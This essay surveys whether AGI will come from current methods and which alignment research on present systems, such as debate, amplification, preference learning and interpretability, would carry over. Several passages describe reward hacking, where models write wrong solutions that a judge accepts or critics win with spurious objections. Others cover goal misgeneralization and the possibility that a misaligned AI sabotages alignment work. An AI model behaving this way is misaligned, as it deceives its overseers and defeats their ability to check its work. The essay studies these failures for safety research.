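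Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are weak evidence about which methods will produce it, and they are unreliable even about the date. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between answers to similar questions. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Most of the forecasters who shortened their estimates presumably did so because current methods were working, but the question covers only the date, and a forecaster could have chosen an earlier date while still expecting AGI to require one more breakthrough.

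Sarma and colleagues usefully split the disagreement about capability into two questions, whether scaling will keep producing gains and whether those gains will lead to general intelligence. Someone can answer yes to the first and no to the second without contradiction.

### What progress in 2025 and 2026 shows

The evidence for continued gains is strong. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, though a later correction lowered recent figures by up to a fifth. By May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and said that its tasks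 could not reliably measure anything longer.

Improvement on unfamiliar tasks is more relevant to the sceptics' case, and Sarma and colleagues say it would be the most informative evidence. In 2025 Shah and colleagues cited the ARC-AGI puzzles, designed to be easy for people and hard for machines, as a test of how well a system learns a new skill on the spot. When the ARC Prize Foundation released a third version in March 2026, no leading model scored more than about half a per cent. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard surrounding software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing its context.

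These results make it very hard to argue that progress within the current paradigm had stalled by 2025. They also count against the prediction that language models would remain unable to solve puzzles unlike those in their training data. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about abilities the tests don't measure. METR's figures come mostly from software tasks and are for a success rate of one half, which would be too low for many jobs. The difference between the two ARC scores shows how much can depend on the code around a model. Developers also train towards whatever people measure, and test questions leak into training data, so scores can rise faster than ability. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers using the AI tools of the time worked 19 per cent more slowly but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster.

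Rising performance doesn't show whether further progress will need a new idea. If known methods have a fundamental limit, results below it would look much the same as they do now. Each new success does raise the lowest level at which such a limit could lie. Sceptics then have to locate the missing ingredient in a smaller set of abilities, and fewer people will find it obvious that known methods can't supply it.

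### When AI does the research

AI systems now contribute to the search for better methods, so a change of paradigm could come sooner than one would expect from past experience. If the field would need thirty years at its present pace to find a fundamentally better approach, automated researchers that made it ten times faster would cut the wait to three. Current methods would also lose much of their head start, because engineers could retrain and rethink designs more quickly.

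However, the same researchers would also improve the field's existing methods, probably first. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up running experiments, building datasets and modelling rewards, all everyday work within the current paradigm. An AI system can quickly test whether a change to a training algorithm helped, but it has much less evidence for judging whether an unfamiliar theory of intelligence deserves years of work. Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger sceptical view, that current systems cannot invent the architectures that would surpass them. If that is right, people would still have to invent those architectures, and automation would mainly extend existing methods.

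Outsiders can't easily judge how much AI research has already been automated. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, and leading work under human supervision falls short of founding a paradigm. Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone relying on long timelines should reconsider once AI has automated more than half of AI research.

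The order of events matters more than their speed. An automated researcher good enough to overturn the field by itself might already be AGI, or close to it. If it was built with known methods, then prosaic AGI would have arrived first. Its alignment would matter even if its successors worked quite differently, because it would be designing them. Shah and colleagues plan for something like this. They hope each generation of aligned AI will do its best to align the next, and warn that a misaligned one might sabotage the work in ways people would find hard to detect.

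Systems well short of AGI might help people find a new method, which then produces the first AGI. Alignment researchers who had focused on prosaic AI would have prepared for the wrong system, and developers might have only months to adapt. Shah and colleagues concede that rapid self-improvement could bring capabilities their approach does not cover before anyone has worked out how to handle them. They propose using AI to accelerate safety research too, but they can't say whether safety research would benefit as much as capabilities research.

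### How high the probability has to be

A 10 per cent chance that AGI would be prosaic was enough for Christiano's argument, because the other 90 per cent was spread over many possible methods. Nobody had conceived of a good number of these, so researchers could not run experiments on them. Prosaic AI only had to be more promising than any other concrete system an alignment researcher could choose to study.

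The comparison is harder when the alternative is a general theory of rational agents that would apply to any AGI. Suppose an hour of prosaic research is *k* times as useful as an hour of theory if AGI is prosaic, and retains a fraction *t* of that usefulness if it isn't. If *p* is the probability of prosaic AGI, prosaic research is the better choice when

*k* × (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *t*) > 1

If *p* is 10 per cent and prosaic work has no value when AGI is not prosaic, it has to be more than ten times as useful as theory when AGI is prosaic. If 30 per cent of its value carries over, the factor falls to about 2.7. If *p* is 50 per cent and nothing carries over, the factor is 2. Christiano's low probability was therefore enough only together with his other premises that work can start now, that much of it transfers, and that it counts for more if AGI comes early.

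By the black-box test, prosaic AGI now looks considerably more likely than not. Known methods have kept improving past several points where critics expected them to stall, and the best-known proposed replacements for language models would still learn from a score. Prosaic AGI is less likely under the 2016 wording, which excludes any system that needs a fundamentally new idea, because continual learning or long-term planning might need one. AGI is even less likely to closely resemble today's language models. Neither the AAAI survey nor the forecasts of AGI's arrival date covered the narrower properties that some safety methods need, such as readable reasoning.

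## Why a known kind of system is easier to study in advance

The comparison between prosaic research and general theory depends heavily on *k*, the number of hours of theory that one hour of prosaic research is worth if AGI turns out to be prosaic. Christiano's first reason for choosing prosaic AI amounts to a claim that *k* is high, because researchers can start studying a known kind of system before anyone has built it.

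### What a known form gives a researcher

If AGI will learn from a score, someone has to supply that score. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the score can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can score someone's driving. Neither can score the design of a city's transit system or a country's economic policy, because no single person can take in enough to judge the result, and the effects on economic growth take years to appear.

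Because prosaic AI learns from a training signal, researchers have a definite problem to work on, which is how to find a signal for tasks whose results people can't judge. They couldn't state the problem this precisely for a wholly unknown kind of machine, since it might not learn from a training signal at all.

When a problem is definite, people can also show that a proposed solution fails. Suppose someone suggests rewarding an AI system whenever its argument convinces a human reader. A critic can describe a false argument that would convince the reader, and the proposer must then fix the method or abandon it. Researchers can also study small versions of a known kind of system. Developers use gradient descent to train both small and large networks, so a researcher can try a training method on a small, cheap network similar to the large one they care about.

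DeepMind has a more pragmatic reason for working from a known kind of system, which is that planning safeguards requires some model of how AI will be built. Much of Shah and colleagues' plan follows from the assumption that AI will learn and search. Learning requires a signal for whether an action was good, so they give priority to amplified oversight, or using AI to help people judge AI. The signal covers only situations that occur in training, so developers also have to look for situations that make the system fail and train on those. And because good oversight takes a lot of resources, a monitor that needs fewer should watch most of what the system does and pass on only the most suspicious cases.

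Shah and colleagues also want an "anytime" plan that developers could carry out at short notice, because they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore prefer safeguards that engineers can easily add to today's training process. They acknowledge that other approaches might offer stronger and more general guarantees, but doubt they would be ready in time.

### The most an unknown detail can cost

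Knowing what kind of system to expect still leaves many details open, and alignment work might depend on one of them. Christiano's 2016 essay argues that there is a limit to how much this uncertainty can slow researchers down.

In the worst case, each possible value of an unknown detail of the future system, such as its architecture, calls for a completely different approach to alignment. Suppose there are three possible architectures, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a researcher has 1,000 hours. If she knows which architecture is coming, all 1,000 hours are useful. If she doesn't, she can spend them all on the most likely one, with a 50% chance that they are useful, which gives her 500 useful hours in expectation. Knowing the architecture in advance would double her expected useful work.

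In general, if the likeliest value has probability *p*, betting on it wastes an expected share 1 − *p* of the work. Out of *T* hours, *pT* are useful in expectation, so the speedup from knowing the detail is at most

*T* / (*pT*) = 1/*p*

If *p* is 0.1, the speedup is at most tenfold. It will usually be smaller, because work on one architecture is rarely worthless for another. Christiano thought the details most likely to matter were large-scale decisions about architecture, where there are relatively few possibilities and so *p* is not tiny.

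The limit assumes, among other things, that researchers can list the possible architectures. If they give a 40 per cent chance to architectures that nobody has imagined, the probability of the most likely one on the list above falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the limit rises from 2 to about 3.3. If nothing on the list is reasonably likely, advance knowledge could be worth almost any amount. Prosaic AI by definition involves no unknown unknowns, so the argument works for it but not for AGI in general.

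The calculation also treats every hour as equally valuable. Suppose instead that progress grows with the square root of the hours, so that doubling the progress takes four times the work. The uninformed researcher then does best by spreading her hours over all three architectures, and can expect about 62 per cent of the progress she would make if she knew the answer. An informed researcher would get that far in 380 hours instead of 1,000, a speedup of 2.6, which is more than the supposed maximum of 2.

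Finally, the work may have to be done in a fixed order. If the second half consists of experiments on the finished system, researchers can't do that half early, even if they guess the architecture correctly. The formula accounts for the disadvantage of not knowing the design, but not for anything else researchers gain by waiting.

### Ord's case for doing research later

Two years before Christiano's essay, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that early work is usually poorly aimed compared with later work, a problem he called nearsightedness. In his example, someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer may later learn that AI was not the most serious risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI research would have solved her problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought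 it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, partly because later researchers would have better tools.

Christiano's formula also gives a factor of ten when *p* is 0.1, but Ord's figure of one-tenth covers more kinds of waste. Suppose a researcher has an even chance of picking the right architecture, an even chance that nobody else would have done the work anyway, and tools half as good as later ones. An hour of her work is then worth one-eighth of a later hour, though uncertainty about the architecture accounts for only a factor of two.

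Ord recognised reasons to act early, but most of them favour activities other than research. An hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of labour later, and correcting a field's course does more good the sooner it happens. The reason most relevant to research is what he called serial depth. Deep research may need a long succession of steps, just as builders can't start on a skyscraper's tenth storey before the ninth. He was least certain of this effect, since the business examples he knew covered a couple of years at most.

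His estimate also assumed a long wait for human-level AI. He relied on surveys that put the chance of it arriving by 2040 or 2050 at 50 per cent, and the problem shrinks as the date comes closer. He also made an exception for early research that shows which parts of a risk deserve attention. Much early work on prosaic alignment could fall under that exception, because it tested which proposals were worth pursuing.

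Knowing what kind of system will be built mainly reduces the risk of studying the wrong kind. Later researchers will still have better tools. Past work offers some evidence of how much those tools matter, because researchers have now worked on two of Christiano's proposals both before and after capable language models existed.

### Amplification and debate before language models

In 2016, alignment proposals were still too vague to program. Within two years, Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI had run small experiments on two of them.

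**Iterated amplification** is meant to build a training signal for hard questions out of answers to easier ones. A person splits a question into smaller questions, gives each to a copy of the current AI system, and combines the answers. The person and the copies together do slightly better than the system alone. Developers then train the system to give the combined answer directly, and copies of the improved system help the person in the next round. If all goes well, the system eventually gives roughly the answers that an enormous team of copies of that person would give.

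Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, using a hand-written program in place of the person. The system learned almost as quickly as one that trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. The experiment showed that the training loop could work without anyone supplying those answers. The researchers noted that it did not test whether people can split up interesting real problems.

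**Debate** rewards each of two opposing AI systems only for convincing the human judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of counting prime numbers. Alice says how many primes there are below some huge number, which the judge can't check. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. In the idealised mathematical version, debate with perfect players lets a judge settle far harder questions than the judge could answer alone or check from a single answer. Whether it works with people depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, as the proposal claims.

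The experiment was much less ambitious than the theory. Two programs debated which handwritten digit was in an image. They argued by revealing a few of its pixels to a simple classifier, which acted as the judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. Irving and colleagues used pixels because conversational AI was still far below human level.

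In his 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano agreed that AI was not yet sophisticated enough for interesting debates, but he thought it more important to find out whether debate was a good idea at all. Researchers could study that question without machines. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) modelled debates mathematically. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) called for experiments on people. It proposed letting humans stand in for AI debaters because machine learning was "currently too primitive to do many interesting tasks", in a passage quoted by Packt Hub.

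The experiments with people revealed a serious flaw. According to the report reproduced in BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose fatal error is very hard to find. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to show the judge which step is wrong. The researchers had fixed other weaknesses in the rules but had no fix for this one. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has since published theoretical work on a form of debate meant to overcome it.

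### Debate with language models

Language models made it possible to test debate on questions in ordinary English, with mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the earlier experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates about a reading passage did not help judges. From 2023, researchers found that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one.

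Carro and colleagues dropped the hidden text and relied on a difference in ability. Copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology before non-expert judges. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only funded exploratory research. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers chose judges so that about half began with a correct general belief about the topic and the rest with a false one.

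Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a comparison condition, where the judge could question a single AI adviser arguing for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. The judges in the debate condition happened to start lower, so the two groups ended only about nine points apart. Guessing would have been right half the time, so 57.6 per cent is a modest result for a method intended to oversee superhuman systems. Accuracy reached 65.3 per cent when the researchers combined several judges' verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones.

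Weaker AI models gained less as judges. Among five commercial models that were not told to hold a particular belief when judging, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79 per cent, though the drop could have been due to chance.

These experiments used debate to advise a judge, but the 2018 proposal was to train models with it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who tried to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge voted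 eight times, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for the solver gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the known correct answers only to monitor the training.

Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to the stability, because developers without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should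 stop.

In early runs of debate, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words restored the balance but prevented some useful explanations. The researchers think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it. They discuss a similar experiment by another group, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

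### How much had to wait

The record supports part of Christiano's claim that alignment was nearly as tractable in 2016 as it would be with prosaic AGI at hand. The debate design that DeepMind tested in 2026 is recognisably the one proposed in 2018. AI systems compete for the verdict of a weaker judge and improve by playing against themselves. The inventors of debate knew little about the models that would eventually be used, so their proposal depended only weakly on the details of those models. They also worked out the theory and, with human volunteers, found a flaw that applies to AI debaters too.

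Researchers couldn't find out whether training would lead to honest debaters, because that depends on the judge's particular weaknesses and on how quickly each player learns to exploit them. No experiment with pixels could have revealed that a language model would favour long objections. The first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking came almost ten years after the essay, from systems that are still not AGI.

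"Nearly as tractable" was therefore too strong. It also fits poorly with the essay's concession that having the system might make researchers several times more efficient. The claim is much easier to defend for inventing methods and finding their flaws than for showing that a method works. A field needs all three, so a lot of alignment research could be started in 2016 but not finished then.

Missing technology doesn't explain every delay. Amplification depends on whether people can break hard problems into parts that others can solve separately, which researchers could in principle have tested with groups of people at any time. In 2018 Christiano suggested such experiments, but thought they might take so many people that it would be easier to wait for machines. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed amplification among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.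 *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) described human decomposition as hard to scale to complex tasks, and proposed training AI models to do it instead. Researchers have used the idea in narrower methods, such as summarising a long text by summarising its parts first. But *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still describes which tasks can usefully be split as an open question.

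### From future systems to present ones

By 2021, language models knew more about some subjects than many of the people using them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, argued in an online essay, "The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models", that researchers should practise on tasks where an existing model could outperform the people supervising it, and work out how those people could get it to do its best. Christiano had wanted a concrete model of future AI to reason about, and Cotra's proposal gave researchers a small version of the future problem to experiment on.

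In 2022, Samuel Bowman and others formally set out a test called sandwiching, which Kenton and colleagues trace back to her essay. In this test, people who know little about a subject use a model to try to match the performance of people who know more. The model's ability lies between the two groups, and the more expert group provides a standard for judging whether the method worked. DeepMind's debate experiment is similar, with a weak judge, a stronger model and correct answers that the researchers withhold.

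Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, applied the same reasoning to strategy. In 2022 he coined the term "nearcasting" for answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world much like today's. This assumption turns a vague question about the future into a more manageable one, such as what a company should do if it could soon build such a system with methods it already uses. But the answers can go out of date quickly. DeepMind's plan resembles a nearcast, with a similarly limited scope. Shah and colleagues prepare for capabilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, and leave more powerful ones for later.

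### Are researchers following convenience?

One reason to work on prosaic alignment is that researchers can do it now. Someone could object that this is like looking for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there, even though you dropped them somewhere else.

Convenience is a legitimate reason to choose a problem that may turn out to be relevant, and AGI may well learn from a score. The complaint about convenience applies more strongly to choices that researchers make within prosaic alignment. The 2019 call for social scientists, in a passage reproduced in the forum post *link openai on why we need social scientists*, observed that safety research often stuck to video games, robotics and simple grid worlds. It said that problems on the human side might appear only in realistic settings, such as discussions of questions that involve values. Kenton and colleagues chose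 mathematics because its answers can be checked, but noted that developers most need debate where no such answers exist, as in open-ended research.

AI judges are also convenient because they are cheap and always available. The study by Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 decisions by AI judges but only 507 by people. Debate gave a clear benefit only to the human judges. Researchers who tested only AI judges would have seen little sign that debate could help the human judges for whom Irving and colleagues designed it.

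## Which findings carry over to other kinds of system

AGI may need something that today's methods lack. Prosaic research would then keep only part of its value, the fraction *t* in the earlier comparison with general theory. Christiano thought a good deal of the value would survive, for three reasons that are easy to run together:

- Gradient descent may still be one component of the new system.
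- The new system may pose the same problems, even if nobody trained any part of it.
- The field gets practice at solving alignment problems.

Findings carry over most directly when a new system shares a component with current ones. If developers one day combine a trained network, which recognises situations, with a planner built on some new theory of thought, the network could still learn the wrong thing from its score and give the planner false information about the world. A method known in 2026 for preventing this would be useful again. But it would deal with only one part of the system, and a part that is safe alone may be dangerous when combined with others. For example, a network that predicts what will persuade people does little harm until a planner uses it to decide what to tell them.

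The problems that prosaic AI shares with other kinds of system don't depend on gradient descent. For example, people struggle to judge advice on subjects they don't understand, whether it comes from a neural network or a kind of system nobody has thought of yet. Christiano argued in a 2016 essay that working with a concrete model is one of the best ways to make progress on alignment, even for someone who is sure that AI will go through at least one qualitative change first.

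Practice is the weakest reason to prefer prosaic AI, because nearly any serious research provides it, as MIRI's theoretical work did. Practice favours prosaic work only to the extent that researchers find their mistakes sooner by experimenting on real systems.

### Aligning the expert systems of the 1960s

In the 2018 interview, Wiblin asked whether alignment techniques from five or ten years earlier would have worked on then-current architectures. Christiano brought up a much harder case, in which researchers spent the 1960s working out how to align expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from hand-written rules. Some people would look back on that as a sad waste, but he said he didn't feel that bad about it.

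One of his reasons was that if AI takes fifty years to build, the details of the earliest alignment work matter less anyway. Another was that many of the philosophical difficulties are the same for expert systems as for neural networks. He would also be fairly happy if researchers took each promising technique, spent perhaps fifteen years learning to align it, and then moved on to the next. Some of that work would turn out to be useless, but he accepted this because the research would have been done on whichever technique turned out to matter.

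A hospital program might have several hundred rules, each linking some symptoms and test results to a drug. Alignment researchers working on such a program might have written software to find rules that contradict each other. They might also have made the program list every rule behind a recommendation, so that a doctor could spot the bad one, and found a way to correct that rule without disturbing the others. None of this would help with a neural network, which has no list of rules to check.

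Other parts of their work would have lasted. Somebody would have had to decide what the program should do when no rule covered the patient, and whether it should follow the doctor's wishes or the patient's. If the hospital judged the program by how quickly patients went home, the team might have noticed that it could do well by discharging them too early. They would also have faced the question of how a doctor can check advice based on more medical knowledge than the doctor has. These questions are all still open for language models.

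However, the team would have missed a class of problems. Nobody trains an expert system against a score, so they would have had no reason to ask what a search through billions of weights might find. For Christiano, that question is close to central. The shared component would have contributed nothing to *t* in this case, and any findings that carried over would have come from shared problems and from practice.

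A theorist could use this against him, arguing that if the philosophical questions are what lasts, researchers might as well study those directly and leave the hospital program alone. The best answer is probably that, without the program, they wouldn't have known which questions to study. The problem of the early discharges is obvious once there is a hospital, a program and a target, but much less obvious to someone thinking about rational agents in general. The thought experiment can't show whether this answer is right, though, because it is a claim about how people come up with ideas.

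Christiano's picture of a field that works through one technique after another also requires plenty of time. Researchers who started in 1960 and changed subject every fifteen years would have completed four rounds by 2020. If developers went from a new method to AGI in three years, researchers wouldn't have time for even one round. He also remarks that early details matter less over fifty years. This makes the loss smaller if early work doesn't transfer, because later researchers would have done most of the work anyway, but it doesn't show that the work transfers.

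### Learning from human preferences

One alignment method has already carried over to several kinds of system. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train systems to do things that nobody can score with a formula, such as scrambling an egg. A person could watch and score the attempts, but a system may need thousands of hours of practice, and paying someone to watch all of it would cost far too much. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict the person's judgements and used its predictions as the reward.

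The person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The second network, the reward predictor, gives every moment of a clip a number. If these add up to *A* for one clip and *B* for the other, the probability that the person prefers the clip with total *A* is taken to be

*e*<sup>*A*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*A*</sup> + *e*<sup>*B*</sup>)

If two clips have total scores of 2 and 1, the predictor assigns a probability of about 73 per cent to the person choosing the higher-scoring clip. If the person chooses the other one, gradient descent adjusts the predictor to make that choice more probable. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Meanwhile, the system trains to raise its predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

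Christiano and colleagues first tried this on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the system. In the usual versions of some robot tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls over, so the system can learn that falling is bad. The researchers removed such endings so that human feedback was the only guide to what the system should do.

With 700 comparisons, the system came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score on eight simulated robot tasks. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the system learned a lot on most of them and matched or beat ordinary training on some. But with real human feedback it never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another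 car. The researchers then turned to a task where it wasn't clear how anyone could have written a formula for the score. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time.

Researchers soon extended the same group of methods to games that require a lot of exploration. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes a version that also used recordings of people playing, and learned games such as Montezuma's Revenge. Atari was convenient for this research because the games have a true score, which researchers could compare with the learned reward to see where the two differed.

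Language has no such score, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied nearly the same method to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Others had already used the method for narrower tasks such as summarising. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, which the model first learned to imitate. They then ranked several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to give answers with a higher predicted reward.

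Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 per cent of the computation used for GPT-3. This training made the model worse at some standard language tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training.

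The method used to train InstructGPT started with one-legged robots, and hardly any of its details carried over. The robot began with random movements, while InstructGPT began with a model that could already write. The reinforcement learning algorithm was different, and so was what people compared. The basic procedure did carry over, which was to ask people to compare two examples, train a network to predict their choices, and then train the system to produce what that network predicts people will prefer.

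The researchers also no longer had an independent measure of success. With Atari they could look up the true score, but they judged InstructGPT mainly by contractors' preferences, which they had also used to train it. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked it about as much, which makes the result more credible. But contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, and they could prefer a wrong answer.

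### From answers to agents

Developers still use the method. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data used during reinforcement learning among the training texts for Claude Opus 5, but does not indicate how much they contributed. Agents that use tools are a harder test because there is much more to compare. An agent may search a database, misread the result, try again and then write a confident report. Someone who sees only the report may prefer it to a better one.

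*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automated judges could pick the better of two complete records of an agent working on the same task with the same tools. The records averaged about 11 turns and ranged from 2 to 64. Around 70 per cent came from agents' ordinary attempts, and the researchers produced the rest by introducing errors, such as dropping one of the user's conditions halfway through. They also made some of the bad records differ from good ones by only a few words, so that judges couldn't rely on length or style.

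In tests, networks that output a score, models trained to compare and explain, and general-purpose language models acting as judges all performed poorly, and accuracy fell sharply on long records. This matters for transfer because a preference method can be no better than the preferences it learns from. In 2017 a person needed three to five seconds to compare two clips of a robot, but nobody can judge an agent's long piece of research from a short excerpt, because the mistake that ruined it may have come forty turns earlier.

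Specialised training helps with narrow tasks such as judging an agent's use of tools. *One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) trained small models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, to do this. Their accuracy rose by up to 14.28 per cent, and they beat much larger general models, including OpenAI's o3, at choosing the better of two responses. But the training pairs came from rules that score tool calls, not from human preferences. The method kept the comparison between two responses as a mathematical device, whereas researchers used it in 2017 because nobody could write the rules.

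All of these systems are neural networks trained to improve a score. The record from robots to agents therefore shows that a method can carry over to new domains, new architectures and much larger models, as long as they are still trained by gradient descent. It is much weaker evidence about machines with no trained component. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged a related limit: their work on existing models did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman ones. They accepted this limit because working on existing models let them see what worked, and because debate and amplification use preference learning as a building block.

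### The same failure in different systems

Failures may transfer better than methods. The 2017 experiments contained a clear case of reward hacking. In one variation, Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, so the reward predictor got no data on the system's later behavior. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The predictor had captured only part of the game, and the system learned to do well on that part.

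InstructGPT had a milder version of the problem. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it discussed the size of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin and offered several possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues had told their contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general. Four years later, in DeepMind's experiment on debate, a much stronger model learned to write wrong mathematical solutions that its judge accepted.

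A researcher who had seen only the Pong result could have predicted that when a system trains for long enough against a network that has learned to stand in for human judgement, it will tend to find whatever the network gets wrong. This prediction doesn't depend on the type of network, and it probably doesn't depend on gradient descent either. The hospital program that sent patients home early would still have been an example if some other kind of search had chosen its rules.

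The remedies were much more specific to each system. For Pong, the remedy was to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. That also applies to language models, and Ouyang and colleagues collected some comparisons on later versions of the model, although most came from the version that had only imitated people. But collecting more comparisons doesn't help if the judge is fooled every time. DeepMind's researchers needed a critic, and then had to limit it to 150 words, a limit that the Pong experiments could not have suggested.

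Goal misgeneralization is a different failure, which can occur even when the score is perfectly good. Suppose a system is rewarded for fetching a coin in a platform game, and during training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. "Fetch the coin" and "run to the right" produce identical behaviour, so training doesn't distinguish them. If someone later moves the coin, the system may run straight past it. Shah and colleagues include this risk in their safety plan and distinguish two explanations. The system's goal may change with its situation, or the system may have had a different goal from the one its developers assumed, and the new situation revealed it.

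MIRI's researchers worry about this on a larger scale, and their favourite example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more offspring, yet people want many other things and often prefer to have few children or none. Christiano reported that they find the comparison informative but not decisive on its own. If the comparison holds for trained networks, any strong search could produce the same problem, whether or not it uses gradients.

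In a platform game, researchers can tell two candidate goals apart by moving a coin. A language model's behaviour may fit any number of goals, and researchers have to guess which situation would separate them. Even then, the evidence can be ambiguous. InstructGPT, which was trained almost entirely on English examples, also followed instructions in other languages but often replied in English. It could have learned to give helpful answers in English when its developers wanted helpful answers in any language, or the English replies could equally be a habit or a gap in its ability. The output is the same in each case, so the concept transfers from small agents to large models without the simple test that made it convincing.

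### Tools for looking inside a network

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network is doing from the numbers inside it. Its tools may work on a new system even when the results they gave on the old one don't carry over. This is easiest to see by looking at what each tool needs.

To build a probe for truth, researchers might show a network a thousand sentences, half true and half false, and record the internal numbers that each sentence produces. They then train a simple classifier, the probe, to tell the two sets apart from those numbers. If it succeeds on new sentences, the network carries information about truth in a form that is easy to read off. This method requires only labelled examples and internal numbers, which almost any network has, and researchers have used it on image classifiers, recurrent language models and transformers. But a probe trained on one network is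 normally useless on another, even one of the same design, because nothing forces two networks to store the same information in the same place.

Methods that examine a network's attention apply to fewer kinds of system. They can show, for instance, that a transformer attended to an earlier name when it produced a pronoun. State-space models, a recent kind of recurrent network, instead carry a running summary from word to word. Researchers can study that summary, but a model built only from state-space layers has no attention to examine.

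Findings about standard transformer language models carry over only partly to diffusion language models, which start with a partly or wholly blank text and fill it in over several passes. Many contain a transformer, so researchers can still study attention. However, each word may depend on later words as well as earlier ones, and the model's internal activity changes with every pass. A tool that tracks how a transformer's guess at the next word develops from layer to layer would have to follow guesses for many blanks at once.

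A researcher can look for the pictures that make one unit in an image network respond most strongly, and often recognise what they have in common. Searching for examples that activate part of a network also works for text, although people take in a page of photographs much faster than a page of sentences.

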